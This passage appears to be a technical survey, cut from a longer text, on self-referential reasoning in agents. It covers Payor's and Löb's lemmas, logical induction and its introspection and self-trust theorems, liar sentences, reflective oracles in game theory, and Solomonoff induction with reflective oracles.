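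The objection is correct, but much of the conclusion still holds if we replace "the theory proves" with "the agent is certain" throughout. Suppose an agent satisfies the reflection schema and is certain of its own coherence. Step 2 of the proof holds because the agent is certain that its credences respect logical entailment. Step 5 holds because, by the schema, an agent with credence 1 in "Bx → x" is certain that this credence is above c. So if the agent is certain of B(Bx → x) → x, it is certain of x. But x is no longer guaranteed to be true. An agent that can be certain of η can be certain of other falsehoods about itself, and it can be certain that everyone will cooperate even if they won't. The reference entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic generalisation as only a possibility.

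### Belief, reliability and trust

Demski's *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (November 2025) returns to the two theorems. It calls □x *belief* in x, □x → x the *reliability* of that belief, and □(□x → x), or belief in that reliability, *trust*. By Löb's theorem, trust implies belief. Belief also implies trust, because □x → x follows from x. So an agent that believes only what it can prove trusts its judgment about x exactly when it believes x.

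A person may be confident that her opinion about x is accurate and also think x very unlikely. For example, someone who gives snow a probability of 0.01 can be nearly certain that if she ever gave it more than 0.9, it would snow. Demski thinks this alone shows that Löb's theorem could not extend to probabilities.

He also finds cooperation based on Löb's theorem fragile. If one program reasons in ordinary arithmetic and the other in arithmetic plus the statement that arithmetic is consistent, the difference can keep them from cooperating. The choice of starting theory should matter little to two reasoners who are highly confident in both.

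Payor's lemma looks more promising to Demski, though he has not found a general way to make decisions with it. With Löb's theorem, an agent can search for the best outcome x it could bring about by making belief in x reliable. An agent using Critch's strategy, which is based on Payor's lemma, cooperates if it knows that everyone would cooperate if they all believed that everyone was cooperating. The agent must therefore already know what counts as cooperating in its game. Demski tried to construct a general procedure by analogy, but the argument that it is equivalent to the procedure based on Löb's theorem uses Löb's theorem itself, so the argument fails for probabilities.

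A reply to Demski's essay objects to the word "reliability". If an agent arranges for its belief in x to bring x about, the belief will be accurate, but its accuracy is no reason to favour x. Depositors who withdraw their money because they expect a run on their bank have reliable beliefs in this sense. The reply instead calls □x → x *hope*, and argues that an agent should arrange for it only when x is worth having. When x is bad, an agent that acts to make its own prediction true is a fatalist, however accurately it knows what it believes.

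## Does a reasoner with limited computing power learn its own probabilities?

No known program computes the credences of the reflective agent that Christiano and his co-authors described, and agents in probability frames know every logical consequence of what they know. A reasoner with limited computing power has to work out its credences, and it can be uncertain about logic as well as the world. Suppose it hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require the reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A credence of about 1/10 would be more sensible.

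For such a reasoner, introspection is a logical problem too. If a known program computes its credences, then "my credence in φ today is above 0.7" is a fact about that program's output, much as the digit's value is a fact about π. The reasoner may not know such facts at first but might learn them.

In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI describe a computable reasoner that learns its own probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents their method as a way to assign probabilities to statements the reasoner has neither proved nor disproved.

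### A market in sentences

On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. The price of φ is the reasoner's credence in φ that day, and a share of φ is worth 1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A slow *deductive process* outputs theorems over time. On day n, it might output every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy on each day n, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy or sell, based on all the prices up to and including that day's. The formula must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price changes the trade only slightly.

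A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The possible gains and losses are those under any assignment of truth values that fits the theorems announced so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever. A trader that buys one share a day gains 0.50 a day once the theorem has appeared, and can lose at most what it spent before then.

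A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. The traditional ban on sure losses is much stricter, since a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the agent doesn't can win money for certain. A logical inductor may lose money to a trader that knows more, but it can't keep losing forever to a strategy that a program can produce efficiently.

Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute such prices. Their algorithm first merges the traders into one, giving less weight to those further down a list and stopping any that exceed a budget. It then needs prices at which the merged trader cannot profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that these exist. Because the trader's strategy is continuous, some set of prices stays the same when we raise the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lower the price of each one it would sell. At those prices, the trader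 buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, so it gains nothing. The algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, and so at most 1 in total. The search succeeds because each day's trades involve only finitely many sentences, whereas the fixed-point argument for the reflection schema had to cover all sentences at once.

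The reasoner's probabilities may break the laws of probability on any particular day, but the probability of each sentence converges, and the limits obey those laws. The reasoner also learns patterns long before the deductive process confirms them. If a program can efficiently list a series of theorems, the probability that the reasoner assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the theorem's shortest proof is far too long to have appeared by then.

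### Learning today's prices

The introspection theorem applies to any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write out efficiently. For each day it also takes two probabilities, aₙ and bₙ, which may be fixed numbers or may come from continuous formulas in the prices. Finally, it takes any efficiently computable sequence of positive margins δₙ that shrinks to 0. Writing Pₙ for the prices on day n, the theorem states that there are positive error terms εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day:

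1. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ.
2. If Pₙ(φₙ) does not lie between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

Suppose the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8, and that on some day the margin is 0.01 and the error term is 0.02.

| Today's credence in φ | Credence in "my credence in φ today is between 0.6 and 0.8" |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | Above 0.98 |
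| 0.605 | No guarantee |
| 0.595 | No guarantee |
| 0.55 | Below 0.02 |

The proof shows how a trader could profit if a reasoner kept making errors about its own prices. Suppose the price of φ is 0.70, but the price of "the price of φ today is between 0.6 and 0.8" is only 0.90. A trader's formula can use both prices, so it can identify the second sentence as underpriced without any information about φ or how the reasoner sets its prices. The trader buys a share for 0.90. Eventually the deductive process works through the reasoner's program, confirms what the price was, and makes the share worth 1. If errors of this size kept recurring, the trader would gain at least 0.10 each time, and it could keep its risk below 1 by holding no more than one unconfirmed share. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so errors of this size must eventually stop.

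The margins exist because a trader's purchases must change continuously with the price of φ. They have to rise gradually from nothing at 0.6 to a full share at 0.6 + δₙ, rather than jump as soon as the price passes 0.6. The trader therefore has little influence on the reasoner's opinions when φ's price is close to 0.6.

The theorem gives an approximate form of positive introspection. The intervals from 0 to 0.02, from 0.01 to 0.03, and so on up to 1 overlap, so any credence between 0.005 and 0.995 is at least 0.005 from both ends of one of them. There are only finitely many intervals, so from some day on, whenever the reasoner's credence in φₙ is in that range, it will be at least 99 per cent sure that the credence lies in a particular interval of width 0.02 that does contain it. The same argument works for any other width and any other level of confidence short of certainty. Under the reflection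 schema, by contrast, an agent is certain that each of its credences lies in every open interval around it, with no learning period.

A related theorem shows that the difference between the reasoner's probability for φₙ and its expected value for that probability shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the reasoner comes to satisfy averaging approximately.

### Does this revive the betting argument for introspection?

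Roush objected that Uchii's bookmaker was only exploiting the agent's ignorance of its own credences. That objection has less force here, because a reasoner fails the logical induction criterion only if it keeps losing to a pattern that a program could efficiently have exploited, while the relevant facts are being revealed. Even a thousand losses to a trader are not enough by themselves. The agent at world x faces a single bet in a single situation, so it has no such opportunity to learn.

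The argument still depends on what the traders can see. They can see the day's prices, so they can easily spot mistakes about them. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a variation in which traders see no prices and can only sample truth values, with each sentence coming out "true" with probability equal to its price. The proof above would not carry over directly to that market. Zollman and Dorst's question of whether an agent's own credences are part of its evidence therefore becomes a question about how the market is designed.

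### Prices for liar sentences

Suppose Alice's boss now offers her a bonus every day on the same terms as her promotion. For a logical inductor, the corresponding sentences are χ₁, χ₂, …, where χₙ is equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below p" for a fixed rational number p between 0 and 1. *Logical Induction* proves that the price of χₙ on day n converges to p as n grows.

If the price were well below p on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on those days, and a trader could pay less than p for shares sure to be worth 1. If the price were well above p on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling. The proof works for any efficiently computable margin, so from some day on the price stays within 1/n of p, and from some later day within 2⁻ⁿ.

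This doesn't conflict with the introspection theorem, which guarantees nothing for prices this close to p. With p = 0.8, the reasoner assigns a probability of about 0.8 to its price being below 0.8. The proportion of the sentences that have been true so far also keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80 per cent.

The agent that satisfies the reflection schema has credence exactly 1/2 in the liar sentence π, and π is false. A logical inductor can't treat its daily liar sentences with threshold 1/2 the same way. If it priced every one at exactly 1/2, they would all be false, and a trader could profit without limit by selling them for 0.50. The price has to fall slightly below 1/2 on some days and not on others, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict well enough to exploit.

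Without continuity, there might be no acceptable price. If a trader could buy χₙ whenever its price was below 1/2 and sell it otherwise, the trader would profit at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

### Trust in later prices

A logical inductor also forms reasonable expectations about its future credences. For any later day f(n), such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ, its credence in φₙ on day n approaches the credence it expects to have in φₙ on day f(n), as n grows. It doesn't persistently think φ is improbable while expecting to find φ probable tomorrow.

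The self-trust theorem is stronger. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, and that rises continuously to 1 as the price climbs from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ. Then

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · w] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[w],

where Eₙ is the reasoner's expected value on day n, 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to 0. Roughly, conditional on its later credence in φ being above 0.95, the reasoner's credence in φ today is at least 0.95. This is Dorst's principle of Trust, with the reasoner's later credences in place of those that its evidence supports.

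The rough version overstates the result when the condition is improbable. If the reasoner assigns probability 0.001 to its later price exceeding 0.95, both sides of the inequality are at most about 0.001, so an error of 0.01 makes the comparison uninformative. Such errors vanish in the long run, but the probability of the condition may vanish too.

The continuous weight matters because of liar sentences about the future. Let φₙ be equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If that price turns out to be 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so the reasoner should give φₙ a very low probability conditional on such a price. A version of the theorem with a sharp cut-off at 0.5 would wrongly require this conditional probability to be at least about 0.5. Under the weighted version, the reasoner can generally trust its later opinions while expecting them to be slightly wrong about such sentences.

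A consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but a logical inductor that learns from such a theory becomes almost certain that any proof of a contradiction in it would be very long. For any computable function f, the inductor's credence on day n that the theory has no such proof of f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. Its credence that the theory has no such proof of any length converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1.

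### When does the learning happen?

These theorems apply to a whole series of claims such as "my credence in rain on day 50 is above 0.7", one for each day. They imply little about any single claim in the series, and nothing about a particular day. One could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense and the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader's gains over a million days are finite.

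Anyone can find the introspective error on day n by running the program and comparing the prices, but the theorem gives no date after which the error will stay below 0.02. For provable sentences in general, *Logical Induction* shows that no computable function can supply such dates, because such a function would give us a general method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists. Suppose that for any sentence φ and any error, the function named a day after which φ's price would stay within that error of 1 if φ were provable. To find out whether φ was provable, we could search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which φ's price violated one of these bounds. Sentences that are not provable have limiting prices below 1, so one of the two searches would always succeed.

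This leaves open whether particular series of introspective claims have useful bounds. Garrabrant and colleagues do not offer the algorithm for practical use and call its running time "abysmal". The algorithm shows that a computable reasoner can acquire approximate self-knowledge, but a person or machine with a deadline could not rely on it.

### Asking an oracle

A different approach gives a program immediate access to facts about its own probabilities. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider programs that can toss coins and consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. The question is always whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle is *reflective* if it meets two conditions:

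- If the probability is greater than p, it always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it always answers no.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, so "yes" guarantees only that the probability is at least p, and "no" only that it is at most p. A program can query the oracle about itself and halve the range of possible values with each question, so after ten questions it knows its own probability of outputting 1 to within 1/1024. More questions can give any desired precision, but no finite number of answers shows that the probability is exactly 0.7. The reflection schema has a similar gap.

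The random answers prevent a liar paradox. Suppose a program queries a reflective oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that the oracle has to answer yes with probability exactly 1/2. If the query is about 0.8 instead, the oracle must answer yes 20 per cent of the time, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8. The program's output is random, whereas each of the logical inductor's liar sentences is definitely true or false and only hard to predict.

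Fallenstein and colleagues designed these oracles for game theory. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. If both players are programs and each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. With a shared reflective oracle, each can query which action has the higher expected payoff, and the oracle's random answers make each play heads half the time. In general, the players' strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same kind of oracle for games with several moves, including games whose rules the players do not know.

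No computer can serve as a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes to the question "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2?" The program could then output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Its output would be fixed, so the oracle would have to answer correctly every time, and the estimate would reveal the answer. But the program would then output 0 if the answer was yes and 1 if it was no, making the answer wrong either way. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracles are nevertheless *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, without ever indicating how close they are. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are also limit computable, but its prices on each day are fully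 computable.

### A predictor with access to its own forecasts

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies these oracles to learning. *Solomonoff induction* predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s by weighing many hypotheses about its source, with simpler ones counting for more. The ordinary version cannot include hypotheses that make free use of the predictor's own forecasts, because those forecasts are harder to compute than the hypotheses. With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses include the predictor itself and any hypothesis that a program can compute from its forecasts. None of these hypotheses can ever outscore the predictor by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the hypothesis.

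This rules out lasting bias, by an argument similar to the one about traders. Suppose the predictor repeatedly gives 1 a probability of 0.7, but 1 comes up 80 per cent of the time. A rival hypothesis could replace 0.7 with 0.805 and copy all the other forecasts. On a logarithmic score, it would gain an average of about 0.026 per bit where it made the change, and its total gain would eventually exceed any fixed amount. Kusum proves that the predictor's average error goes to 0 on every sequence. This also holds when the average counts only forecasts in some range, provided that the range has soft edges and the forecasts keep falling in it. The general result for logical inductors is weaker. Their average error keeps returning to 0, but it is guaranteed to stay there only if the reasoner learns the outcomes soon enough. Kusum's predictor sees each bit before it forecasts the next.

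Kusum's convergence theorem also covers rules that restrict only some of the bits. The rules may depend on the oracle, which Kusum finds rather unnatural, but one natural case concerns introspection. Suppose the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, and each even-numbered bit is 1 if the predictor gave the bit before it a probability above 0.7 of being 1, and 0 otherwise. To predict the even bits, the predictor has to know its own previous forecast, and the theorem implies that it learns to do so. The probability it gives to the next bit being 1 approaches 1 when the previous forecast was 0.71 or more, and approaches 0 when that forecast was 0.69 or less. As in the introspection theorem for logical inductors, the guarantee doesn't cover forecasts in a narrow band around the threshold, but the band can be as narrow as one likes.

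Unlike the logical inductor's errors, the predictor's errors have a limit. Outside the band, the predictor will miss by more than 0.1 on at most about 35(K + c) occasions, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses the rule in terms of the predictor's forecasts, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The limit doesn't restrict when the misses happen, so they could all come after the first billion bits.
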